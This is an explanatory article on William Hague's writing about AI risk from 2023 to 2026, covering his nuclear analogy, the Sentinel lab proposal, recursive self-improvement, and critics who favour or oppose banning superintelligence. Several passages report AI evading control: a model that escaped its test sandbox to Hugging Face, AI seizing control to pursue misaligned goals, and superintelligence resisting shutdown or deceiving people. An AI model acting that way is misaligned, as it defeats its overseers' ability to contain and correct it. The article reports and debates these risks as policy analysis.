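# William Hague's Times columns on the dangers of advanced AI

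## Who William Hague is and where he has written about AI

William Hague is a former leader of the British Conservative Party and a former foreign secretary who now writes a weekly column for the London newspaper The Times. Since 2023 he has often written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) in the newspaper, on its podcast, in lectures and in policy reports. He believes that AI offers Britain great benefits but also threatens it, and that governments will have to change how they work to handle either the benefits or the dangers.

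### Career and platform

William Hague studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, took a business degree at INSEAD in France, and worked for Shell and the consultancy McKinsey before entering Parliament in 1989, according to *William grew up in South Yorkshire*, the biography on his website. Conservative MPs chose him as leader in June 1997, just after Tony Blair's Labour Party had beaten them heavily. He resigned as leader after losing the 2001 general election to Blair, with whom he later wrote about AI.

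His time as foreign secretary, from 2010 to 2014, is more relevant to what he writes now. He took part in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, won United Nations backing for military intervention in Libya, and spent much time on efforts to end the war in Syria, which by his own account were fruitless. After leaving the House of Commons in 2015, he chaired the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, for five years. He was elected chancellor of the University of Oxford, a largely ceremonial post, in November 2024 and took office in February 2025.

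This record gives him authority on treaties, rival powers and how government operates under pressure, but much less on how AI systems work or how fast they will improve. On those questions he relies on researchers and companies, as most columnists do.

Hague's biography, which dates from around the end of 2024, also lists a directorship at Intercontinental Exchange, which runs financial markets, and advisory posts at the bank Citi, the law firm Linklaters and the consultancy Hakluyt. It lists no role at an AI developer.

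Hague has a seat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, but took leave of absence in 2021, the year he joined The Times. Asked why in *Hague the Older*, a profile for the parliamentary magazine The House (Rodgers, 2022), he said he was enjoying a different stage of life and would not sit "voting for hours and hours" when it made less difference than in the Commons. Rodgers adds, in paraphrase, that he considers his Times column a more influential platform than the Lords. His leave fits that view, since a peer on leave takes no part in debates or votes, so the column became his main way of pressing a case on ministers.

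In the same profile, Hague told Rodgers that Labour's great weakness was its failure to stand for the future, and that the obvious remedy was a strong programme on education, science and technology. The profile does not mention AI, but the remark is an early sign of where his interests were heading. In February 2023 he and Blair published a joint paper on British science and innovation, so he was already writing about technology policy when AI became front-page news.

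### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Shortly afterwards, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on AI development (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). They wrote that the technology posed "profound risks to society and humanity".

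At the start of May, it emerged that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells) underlies the new chatbots, and he said he had resigned to speak about the dangers. He said he had changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He compared the human brain, which has about 100 trillion connections, with the technology behind ChatGPT, which has between half a trillion and one trillion. Yet he estimated that GPT-4 holds hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, so he thought it might have a better way of learning than the brain does. AI systems can also pass copies of what they have learned to each other almost instantly, which people cannot do.

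In the nearer term, Hinton feared that governments and criminals would use AI to sway elections and fight wars. He suggested an international agreement like the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention. Hamilton pointed out that the convention had not prevented chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria in 2017 and 2018.

In The Spectator's *The godfather of AI* (2023), an interview from the same month, Hinton saw no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, because China would carry on if the West stopped. The most famous of the worried scientists had thus called a halt impossible within about two months of a large group of experts asking for one. On 7 May, *Time is running out* (2023), an article in The Sunday Times, part of Hague's own newspaper group, set out six ways to contain AI. These included seeking a truce in the AI arms race and widening public deliberation, with Taiwan's online discussion platform Polis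 as the model.

Hague's first dated remarks on AI came a month later, on 8 June, when he told the Times Education Summit in London that the government should "speed up and scale up" the use of AI in education, The Independent reported. Five days later he and Blair published a full report on AI. Hague has made no statement linking his interest to Hinton or the open letter, and the February paper suggests that he would have taken up the subject anyway. But the events of that spring explain why people were suddenly interested in a politician's views on AI.

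### Four terms

Hague, his allies and his critics all rely on a few technical terms, and part of their disagreement comes from loose use of them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do any intellectual task a human can do. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is not AGI. A single system that could draft a contract, diagnose a patient and plan a bridge, each as well as a competent professional, would be much closer to it.

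Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A single system would outdo the best physicist, the best general and the best diplomat at their own work. Some writers include more in the definition. In a June 2026 commentary for RUSI, a former British defence secretary described superintelligent AI as vastly more capable than humans in every domain and also "capable of evading human oversight and control". The second part is a prediction, and whether such a system would escape control is one of the main points in dispute, so it is better to keep it out of the definition.

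Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. For example, a model might write the code for its successor and run the training. If the successor is a better engineer, the next generation should arrive sooner and be better still. Garton Ash (2026) found in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that experts in Silicon Valley expected such a takeoff within a couple of years.

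The argument depends heavily on how much of AI development happens without people. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a sceptical essay from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, lays out the reasoning. If humans can leave the development loop entirely, which the essay calls "a big if", an AI that programs superbly might create AGI, which would then improve itself beyond human understanding.

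By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its own software. Robin Ashby, a retired Liberal Democrat councillor, cited the figure in *AI and Liberal Democracy*, an article on Lib Dem Voice, a website for the party's supporters. He added that human review had become the bottleneck. A reader commented that chatbots write long-winded code, so measuring by volume overstates their contribution. The objection has some force, and AI's share of the code is in any case different from its share of the decisions about what to build. But if human review is the bottleneck, people are still involved in the work, though it is unclear for how long.

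Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It requires very large numbers of specialised chips, and the buildings and electricity to run them. British examples include the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, both of which appear in the National Science and Media Museum's *How Britain can harness the AI revolution*. The largest class, exascale machines, can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. Only the United States and China had them until Europe recently added one, Jupiter. According to Verdict, Hague told the Times Education Summit that people might wonder in a few years about a country that spent £100bn on a new railway and £1bn on a supercomputer for AI.

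### The columns

Hague has written two pieces about AI in The Times that can be dated. Both are known only from people who replied to them in print, and their titles are unknown.

- Week of 30 October 2023: the potential of AI to foster extremism. The evidence is the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Letter in The Times* (2023), a notice of 2 November about a reply by its executive director, Gina Neff.
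- About the second week of June 2026: recursive self-improvement, which Hague called the key new phrase in politics. The evidence is Ashby's article, which refers to a column "this week" and drew its first reader comment on 11 June.

The earlier piece may have been a letter rather than a column. The Minderoo notice calls it a letter, the same word it uses for Neff's reply. Hague was a Times columnist at the time, so the notice may be mistaken, but this is unconfirmed.

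Ashby's article is the better source of the two because it reports how Hague framed the subject and how he ended the column. But it is a summary, and Ashby uses the column to argue for a universal basic income, a land value tax and international inspection of AI, so he is likely to have picked out the sentences he could build on or quarrel with. The article is good evidence that Hague wrote what it attributes to him, but a poor guide to the rest of the column.

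Hague has very probably written other columns on AI, since a weekly columnist produces around 150 pieces in three years. Two second-hand reports, two and a half years apart, are not enough to show how often he wrote about AI or when his views changed.

### Interviews, podcast and reports

The record outside the column is fuller. Hague appears every week on Times Radio, the newspaper's talk station, and presents a monthly edition of its podcast, The Story. The other dated or roughly dated items are these:

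- 13 June 2023: Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, set out a plan for Britain to lead in safe AI. The foreword, which William Hague also carries on his own website, includes a call for ten times the planned increase in national compute.
- 17 October 2023: Citi's *Lord Hague on AI and Government Policy* (2023), a short video for the bank he advises, on remodelling the state.
- By May 2024: The Times' *William Hague talks to AI expert Azeem Azhar*, a podcast episode on how to control the technology and how far it might spread opportunity.
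- 12 January 2025: Blair and Hague (2025), in *The New AI Action Plan*, welcomed the British government's new AI policy.
- 28 April 2025: a lecture at Oxford on global security since the Cold War. Lofthouse (2025), in *Hague Speaks on Global Security*, reported that he called AI "the greatest ever challenge for the modern state".
- 9 June 2025: Policy Exchange's *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (2025), a think-tank report that Hague backed.

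These items differ in how well they show what Hague thinks. The lecture and panel remarks are his own words, though reporters chose which ones to quote. The 2023 report is a joint text with a former opponent and names seven other contributors, so any of the nine may have originated a given proposal. Because Hague signed all of it, it is firm evidence of what he was willing to ask governments for, but weaker evidence of what worried him most.

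The podcast is a less reliable guide to Hague's own views, because he is the host and much of a programme like that consists of the guest's opinions. The line in the episode's title, that unchecked power "ends with bad outcomes", could have come from Hague or from his guest, Azhar, an entrepreneur and investor who writes about AI.

Hague played an even smaller part in the Policy Exchange report. Ed de Minckwitz, a former Downing Street adviser, wrote it, including the detailed recommendations. Hague supported it and contributed a remark about "the fastest, most transformative period in human history".

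## The dangers he named, his comparisons and how his tone changed

Hague was warning about AI by the spring of 2023, some weeks before he spoke at the Times Education Summit or published his report with Blair. He compared AI with the atomic bomb, first in his column and then on the radio.

### The race for the bomb

An undated article on the website of YouGov, the polling company, quotes the column at length. The article is about the open letter calling for a six-month moratorium, which was new at the time, so Hague's column probably dates from late March or April 2023.

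Hague pointed to 1939, when Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might become a new source of energy and lead to extremely powerful bombs. The first breakthrough had come in Nazi Germany, so the United States urgently set out to build the bomb. Hague wrote that once scientists had made the discovery, the development of nuclear weapons "could not conceivably be stopped", and it was imperative to be ahead.

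He thought AI had reached the same point, and he doubted that the letter would have much effect. The United States had gone to great trouble to deny China the most advanced semiconductors, and he saw little reason for it to slow itself down now, or for China to pause its own effort to compete. He wrote that "we are now in a race that cannot be stopped" and quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

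Hague ranked AI with climate change as one of the two main events of our lifetimes. He expected it to transform war, change hundreds of millions of jobs beyond recognition and lead the most successful people to merge their thinking with that of machines. He wrote that it carried "the risk of being an existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival, but that it could also bring "medical advances beyond our dreams" and perhaps new forms of energy.

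The quoted passages don't explain how AI would threaten humanity's survival. The YouGov article then discusses alignment, the unsolved problem of making AI systems act on human values, but this part is not in quotation marks, so the point may be the YouGov writer's rather than Hague's.

Hague was more specific on Times Radio on 2 May 2023, when he said that people must never let AI near nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. He again likened AI to the race for the atomic bomb and said that nobody could undo it.

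### Why nuclear weapons and pathogens

Automating nuclear weapons is dangerous because leaders have so little time to decide. An intercontinental ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour, and early-warning systems sometimes raise false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be wrong. An automated system with authority to respond might have fired, and the Americans would then have had to respond to a real attack. Even an AI that only gives advice could do harm if officers under pressure got used to accepting that advice. In the June 2026 commentary for RUSI, the former defence secretary wrote that we cannot assume "the same luck will hold" with a technology beyond our control.

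A contagious pathogen is dangerous because it copies itself, so a single release can reach every continent and nobody can recall it. Few people know how to cause an epidemic, and very few of those want to, which has been part of the world's protection so far. An AI that gives expert help to anyone who asks would weaken that protection. In October 2023 the British government warned that by 2025 generative AI could help non-state attackers assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Attackers would still need materials and laboratory skill. AI can also help design vaccines, but these take months to make and distribute, and a disease can spread in weeks.

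Hague's rule is much easier to follow for nuclear weapons than for pathogens. A few governments own all the nuclear weapons and could decide to keep AI out of the chain of command. Biological knowledge is spread across thousands of laboratories and journals, and the medical advances Hague hopes for depend on letting AI work with it. Keeping AI away from pathogens would mean restricting which questions models answer and who may ask them, which would hinder some legitimate research.

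### Schools

At the Times Education Summit five weeks after the radio interview, Hague asked for more AI in schools. He thought it could help even out the disparities teachers feel between different parts of the country, according to Stedman (2023) in *Government must ‘speed up and scale up’ AI in education*.

That week, Stedman reported that Matt Clifford, who was advising the prime minister on AI, had warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". Hague evidently saw no conflict between supporting the use of AI and warning of its dangers, and there need not be one, since a country can put AI in classrooms and keep it out of missile silos. Good and bad uses are harder to separate when the same general-purpose model can explain chemistry to a schoolchild and to a terrorist.

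### Extremism and unchecked power

In the autumn of 2023, Hague wrote in The Times about a more immediate danger, the potential of AI to foster extremism. The notice from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy gives his subject but not his reasoning.

Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has described how terrorists could build chatbots to draw users into extremism. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, distinguishes this from using AI to plan attacks or produce propaganda, which people already do. The chatbot would do a recruiter's job, talking to a lonely person at any hour and adapting to their answers. Hall tried some existing bots and found one that professed devotion to Islamic State. Its messages broke no British law because no human had written them.

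In her reply to Hague, Gina Neff called for attention to the whole system around AI. She wrote that wiping personal data would not be enough to keep people safe online. Independent, verified researchers also needed access to the platforms' data, since otherwise regulators were asking companies to "mark their own homework". This is a useful addition to Hague's warning because, if chatbots are radicalising people in private conversations, only the companies that hold those conversations can count the cases without that access.

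By May 2024 Hague had recorded his podcast with Azeem Azhar on unchecked power. The Times advertised it with the prediction that the world would be unrecognisable in five years, which may be Azhar's view. The concern about power fits Hague's 2023 column, because if the winner of a race will rule the world, the race is dangerous even if the AI works as its makers intend.

### Recursive self-improvement

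In the June 2026 column that Robin Ashby answered on Lib Dem Voice, Hague called "recursive self-improvement" the key new phrase in politics. The phrase was already in the news. On 5 June Anthropic had said that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* pointed out a few days later that a market leader has an obvious interest in its rivals stopping, though it considered Anthropic's leaders sincere.

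The feedback loop works like this:

1. Engineers use an AI model to write code, run experiments and check results for its successor.
2. With that help they finish the successor sooner, or make it better, than they could have alone.
3. The successor is better at AI research too, so it takes over work that the earlier model could not do, and the next model arrives sooner still.
4. Eventually the models can do everything the engineers do, and the loop runs without people.

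The loop speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first generation takes 12 months, each new model doubles the speed of research, and each improvement needs one and a half times as much work as the last. The next generations then take 9 months, 6.75 months and about 5 months, and even an endless series, including the first generation, would take only four years in total. If each improvement instead needs three times as much work, the next generations take 18 and then 27 months, so progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting better at research. In practice, shortages of chips and electricity, and the time experiments take, would slow the loop in both cases.

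In the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet built fully self-improving systems but that they "could arrive before most institutions are prepared", Der Spiegel (2026) reported. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, sees a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

When Hague wrote, nobody had an AI that could develop its successor without people, but Anthropic had automated part of the process. Claude was writing most of the company's new code, and that code had to wait for people to review it. That wait limits the speed of the whole process. If writing code takes half the time needed to produce a new model, even instant coding can only double the pace.

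According to Ashby's summary, Hague ended the column by saying that technology ought to make people happier, not use them to serve its own existence. This goes further than the comparison with the bomb, which has no existence of its own to serve. Ashby thought the principle was right but "stated too late and too gently". Ashby also wrote, without attributing either claim to Hague, that the nuclear analogy "is exact" and that arms control came late even for nuclear weapons.

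### How well the atomic comparison holds

Many others have also compared AI to the atomic bomb. The Spectator's *Elon Musk is wrong to call for a pause* (2023), published on 31 March, opened with Einstein's letter and argued that America had been right to race. In July 2026 the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting, according to *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026). People have used the bomb to argue both for hurrying and for agreeing on rules first, so governments cannot decide what to do from the comparison alone.

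Hague's argument about rivalry is sound. Governments that fear losing a race will not stop because scientists ask them to. But the 1940s also show that fear can drive a race even when no rival is close. At the end of the war, Allied investigators learned that Germany had never come near to building an atomic bomb.

Hague's argument is weaker when he moves from saying that nobody can undo a discovery to saying that nobody can stop the race. Governments never uninvented the nuclear bomb, but they limited testing and slowed its spread, and eighty years later only nine states have it. Hague himself negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme as foreign secretary, which would have been pointless if such programmes were unstoppable. The process was slow, though. According to CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, the United States proposed in 1946 that the UN should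 control nuclear resources, but stability can take decades to establish.

The comparison is also poor because the Manhattan Project was a government programme, whereas companies develop most AI. In a 2023 essay for CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank, the historian Niall Ferguson cited Stanford figures showing that private investment in AI reached $92 billion worldwide in 2022, and that companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models that year while universities produced three. "Good luck turning all that off," he wrote. The scale of private development supports Hague's doubts about a pause, but it also means that treaties would not be enough, because governments would have to control firms at home too.

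AI is even harder to control because, unlike an atomic bomb, it has many civilian uses, including in hospitals and schools. Enriched uranium is also scarce and difficult to make, while anyone who has a finished AI model can copy the file.

Researchers at Stanford object to the comparison for another reason. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they argue that AI is less like nuclear war than like nuclear winter, the collapse of climate and harvests that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. They expect harm to spread unpredictably through connected systems, for example when disinformation sows distrust, algorithms increase polarisation and synthetic media weaken democracy. They also fear that talk of sudden extinction will bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

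Nuclear winter is a better model than the bomb for Hague's warning about extremism, which would build up gradually over many conversations. The bomb is a better model for an engineered epidemic or a mistaken missile launch, because a single event could cause most of the harm. Hague mainly used the bomb to explain why countries would race to develop AI, which the Stanford argument doesn't address.

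### The sceptics

Nick Clegg, who sat in the same cabinet as Hague from 2010 and later became an executive at Meta, dismissed tech leaders' dire warnings about AI as "apocalyptic hyperbole" in October 2026. He said it was "just nonsense" that AI would become a Terminator-type robot that would "zap us all" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). He was not responding to Hague, who is not known to have mentioned killer robots.

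In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball makes a more careful case, also against AI warnings in general. He complains that an Anthropic engineer's estimate of at least a 10% risk of human extinction within a decade seems "plucked out of thin air". He wants urgent laws against fraud, child abuse images, copyright violation and political deepfakes, and worries that talk of extinction is a smokescreen for these harms. He is also annoyed by exaggerated promises, such as the forecast by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. He would presumably object to Hague's "medical advances beyond our dreams" too.

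Ball's main example is an OpenAI model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment but got into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. Reporters said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blames the company. She says its staff had turned off the usual safeguards, accidentally left a route to the internet and could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

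Hague could accept all of that. His 2023 warnings require only that people under competitive pressure make mistakes with powerful systems, which by Mitchell's account is what happened at OpenAI. They do not require a machine with a will of its own. The quoted passages of his column also give no probability for Ball to attack. Hague could also point to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, which says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

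Ball's criticism does apply to Hague's use of the word "existential". Hague used it in 2023 without saying, in the passages quoted, how AI would end humanity. The two routes he named a few weeks later could kill enormous numbers of people without killing everyone.

### How his tone changed

Hague's dated statements don't show his alarm rising steadily as AI improved. His strongest language, about an existential threat, comes from spring 2023. The report he and Blair published that June called the opportunities "vast" and the risks "profound", and the summary of his October 2023 video for Citi also mentions both opportunities and threats.

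Hague's most cheerful text is his joint article with Blair of January 2025, *The New AI Action Plan Offers the UK a Way*, which opens with programmes that spot cancer in hospital scans twice as fast and facial recognition that helps police catch violent criminals. Three months later, in his Oxford lecture, he called AI the greatest challenge the modern state had ever faced, and by June 2025 he was backing the Policy Exchange report on superintelligence. The shift in tone probably reflects the occasions more than a change of mind. The January article welcomed a government plan that he and Blair had been urging for two years, while the lecture was about global security.

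In 2023 Hague wrote and spoke mostly about the dangers of what people would do with AI, from governments in a race to extremists looking for recruits. By June 2026 he was writing about AI systems that design their own successors. His language was also milder than it had been three years earlier, if Ashby's summary is fair.

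## What he asked governments to do, and who disagrees

Hague's own columns, as far as their contents can be established, contain more warnings than requests. In the spring 2023 column that YouGov quoted, he argued that nobody could stop the AI race, but the quoted passages include no advice for ministers on how to respond. Robin Ashby wrote on Lib Dem Voice that the June 2026 column ended with a principle about human happiness, and he took Hague to imply that politicians had not yet started to catch up with the technology.

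The clearest requests in The Times come from two articles that Hague wrote with Tony Blair. The first, *Science Is the Single Issue All Our Dreams Depend On* (Hague and Blair, 2023), appeared on 22 February 2023, three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, they asked the government to reorganise its centre around data and AI, give every citizen a digital ID, and build "sovereign AI systems" (systems under Britain's control) and the supercomputers to run them. They mentioned the dangers of technology only in passing and worried mainly that the state would be the last part of society to change.

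### Why stay near the front

Together, Hague's column and the joint texts argue that Britain cannot stop the AI race, so it should stay near the front and develop state capacity, meaning the government's own ability to understand, test, build and regulate the technology.

In June 2023 Blair and Hague argued that a government cannot regulate what it "neither understands nor can predict". Many small countries build no airliners and rely on American or European regulators to certify the ones they buy, but no regulator certifies AI in that way. Most AI expertise was in private companies, which compete with each other and so do not put safety first. Official advisers had overlooked large language models, the technology behind chatbots, until ChatGPT was in the headlines.

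Countries that depend on foreign AI systems also risk losing access to them. According to the blog Memex (2026), the American government alarmed its allies in June 2026 when it shut down Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model, ostensibly for domestic cybersecurity reasons. The episode supports Hague's wish for British capability, but the same post recommended an essay on how hard it would be for Europe to achieve sovereign AI.

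### The June 2023 report

Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth wrote the February paper, *A New National Purpose*. Blair and Hague issued it as their joint report and signed the foreword. In *AI Policy Proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, someone who had worked on the paper and was three years out of university recalled that the team began thinking about a follow-up as soon as they published it.

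The report's main proposal was a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test, understand and control advanced AI. The risks it listed included an existential one, that AI systems smarter than humans and with badly aligned goals might seize control to achieve those goals.

Sentinel would combine research with regulation, under the slogan "regulation is research; research is regulation", because nobody yet knows what a good safety test for AI looks like. Lift inspectors know how much weight a cable should carry and how to check it, but AI researchers have no comparable theory and keep finding new abilities in existing models, so a rule written today may test for the wrong thing. Sentinel's staff would invent tests, try them on the most capable models and use the results to advise on the rules. They would keep some tests secret, because a model trained on them might pass without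 being safe.

Sentinel would study the most advanced systems and make them more capable only if safety improved too. It could also assess whether superintelligence was likely within two years and "help coordinate a slowing-down". The call for a slowdown is surprising because Hague had written only months earlier that nobody could stop the race, although slowing a race is easier than stopping it.

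Companies might at first share details of their models voluntarily, and the law could later require them to. Within five years, Sentinel was to act as the regulator for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. As a guide to the cost, the report cited the AI company DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year. It warned that an underfunded laboratory would be worse than none.

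The government had just created a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, modelled on the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The report recommended that the taskforce's head answer directly to the prime minister and that its spending be exempt from the Treasury's usual business cases. A business case requires officials to predict what a project will deliver, which researchers often cannot do.

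Britain planned to buy 3,000 specialised AI chips, called accelerators, for a national research resource. The report called for 30,000. By its own estimate, OpenAI had used about that many to train a single model.

To show the urgency, the report pointed out that the compute behind the largest training runs was doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, compute would double 20 times in ten years, growing about a millionfold. The report said this rate would probably not hold fully, and a rough calculation shows why. If the price of compute halves every two years, it falls by a factor of 32 in ten years, so a million times more compute would cost about 33,000 times as much. The successor to a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost more than $3 trillion, roughly Britain's GDP in 2023.

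A tenfold increase for Britain is about 3.3 doublings, which the leading companies would match in 20 months at that rate. Buying 30,000 chips once would help researchers test and study AI, but it would not keep Britain near the front for long.

Lewis (2026), in *Editorial*, pointed out that Blair's institute, which published the report, also receives large sums from Larry Ellison, co-founder of the technology company Oracle. Oracle sells computing services, which is a reason to look carefully at the institute's case for more compute. Nothing suggests that the money influenced Hague.

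**Conditions on access.** Researchers who wanted more of the public compute would face more outside scrutiny and have to show that they would use it responsibly. Commercial providers would check the identity of very large customers, much as banks do. The report also said that laboratories "should be required or encouraged" to report training runs at or above the scale of GPT-4. The difference between requiring and encouraging matters a lot, because a company that owns its data centres never has to apply for public compute or pass a provider's checks, so a duty to report is the only one of these measures that would bind it.

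Under the proposals on deepfakes, AI companies would have to label synthetic media and embed hidden signals that make it easier to detect. Social media platforms would have to remove unlabelled fakes or pay fines, and political advertisers could not use synthetic media at all. Labels work well for large companies with reputations to protect, but less well for people who run a leaked or open model on their own computers, a problem the report discussed separately.

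The report proposed that Britain push for a new UN framework or treaty covering only the most urgent dangers, because the UN's existing plans mixed AI safety with matters such as internet access. Besides limits around nuclear weapons and pathogens, governments would discuss banning AI that copies itself, deceives people strategically or impersonates them without permission. The report also suggested that highly capable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) might "ultimately prove too dangerous" to develop.

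### The position in 2025

*The New AI Action Plan* (Blair and Hague, 2025), their second joint article in The Times, appeared in January 2025. It quoted the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that agents might "join the workforce" that year as an example of how fast the technology was advancing. It didn't repeat the suggestion that agents might be too dangerous to build, and the only risk it named was falling behind other countries.

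They welcomed a plan by Matt Clifford, the prime minister's AI adviser, which included 20 times more capacity for the national research resource, new public datasets and places to try out AI-enabled robots under special rules. The twentyfold increase equals a little over two years' growth at the rate in their 2023 report. They worried that the plan would not be carried out, because both men remembered from government how ministers could give orders in Downing Street and see nothing happen. They asked the prime minister to overrule departments that got in the way.

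In June 2025 Hague wrote a foreword to a Policy Exchange report on superintelligence. Its author, Ed de Minckwitz, proposed an Office for Superintelligence modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that checks the government's finances. The new office would advise public bodies and audit how well the government was preparing, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. The report also proposed an AI minister in every department, a "superintelligence council" made up of those ministers, and compulsory training for senior officials.

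Hague wrote that he and others had "won the argument that AI must be embraced" and now faced the harder task of redesigning government. These proposals would help ministers cope with superintelligence if it came. Unlike Sentinel, the office would not test AI models or help slow their development. Between 2023 and 2025, the texts Hague put his name to focused less on controlling AI and more on using it and preparing for it, though he never withdrew the earlier proposals.

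### What Britain did

Five days after the June 2023 report, the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce and said he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The appointment came so soon that the report probably didn't cause it. That November, Britain held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into what is now the AI Security Institute.

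The institute is the closest existing body to Sentinel. Its technical staff test leading models, but it depends on companies to cooperate and is not the core of a regulator. It also has much less money than the report recommended. The American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies a budget of about $80 million for the institute, well under a tenth of DeepMind's £1 billion.

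On compute, the government did more than it had planned but less than the report wanted. In October 2023 it ordered 5,000 graphics chips, the usual kind of AI accelerator, according to Readly's *Government orders 5,000 gpus for 'britgpt'* (2023). The report had wanted 30,000. Blair and Hague had also asked for an exascale supercomputer within a year, which Britain did not get.

The UN did not produce the narrow treaty either. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Governing AI for humanity*, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended policy dialogue, help for countries with less capacity, a data framework and a global fund in September 2024. These proposals are much closer to the broad agenda that the 2023 report advised against.

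British policy came closer to the 2023 proposals in November 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", ABC News reported. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit, and wants human control "at every level" of AI development. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the core principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

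There is no evidence that Hague influenced Burnham. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), which also includes the transcript, the Labour MP Liam Byrne wrote that his committee's report on AI safety, a fortnight earlier, had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. Burnham quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. Hague was early to ask for some of these things, as were many researchers and officials.

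### China

In June 2023 a writer for ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative supporters, accepted half of Hague's programme. He wanted the taskforce to have the independence and money that Blair and Hague had asked for. But he thought efforts at international regulation were "inevitable non-starters", because China uses AI for censorship and surveillance and has a completely different vision of its future. He also opposed a pause.

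The best reply is that rivals can agree without sharing values if they fear the same accident. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The 2023 report argued that the Chinese Communist Party also wants AI that it can control, though often for different reasons, and proposed starting with loose principles that nobody would enforce. China and the United States both signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, so talks were possible.

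The objection is much stronger against rules that would require a country to give something up. Other governments could detect an atmospheric nuclear test from far away, but a large training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. China is also no longer the only obstacle. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

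### A ban on superintelligence

Des Browne, a former defence secretary, thinks Hague's approach is too weak. In his RUSI commentary, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he proposes that Britain ban the development of superintelligence at home, then build a coalition for a worldwide ban. He also signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until the public consents and scientists agree that it can be safe.

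Browne disputes the idea that it is better to be ahead in the race to build superintelligence. He argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. A country that builds a nuclear weapon controls it, but he argues that nobody has a method of controlling a superintelligent system. If he is right, it makes no difference which country wins the race, because the winner gets no advantage. He therefore thinks every government has an interest in a ban.

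Support for this view has grown in Parliament. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one speaker called for a moratorium and an international agreement, and said that each company hurries because its competitors do (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence (UnHerd, 2026).

A common reply is that Britain has no power to stop AI. The Spectator Australia's *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026) compared peers who want to regulate superintelligence to Caligula declaring war on Neptune. This is a good objection to a purely national ban, since most of the leading companies are American or Chinese, and Google could move Google DeepMind's work away from its London headquarters. It is weaker against Browne, who wants the British ban as the first step towards a wider one.

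A better reply for Hague is that a ban would need something like Sentinel. It is not obvious where superintelligence begins, so somebody would have to decide which systems came too close to it, using tests that do not yet exist, and check that other countries were applying the same limit. Browne calls prohibition a "sure-shot" way to keep humans in control, but it works only if inspectors can find the people who break it. Browne is right, though, that the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests cannot stop anyone. Even if a laboratory finds that a model is dangerous, only a law can keep the company from building it.

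### Too late and too gently

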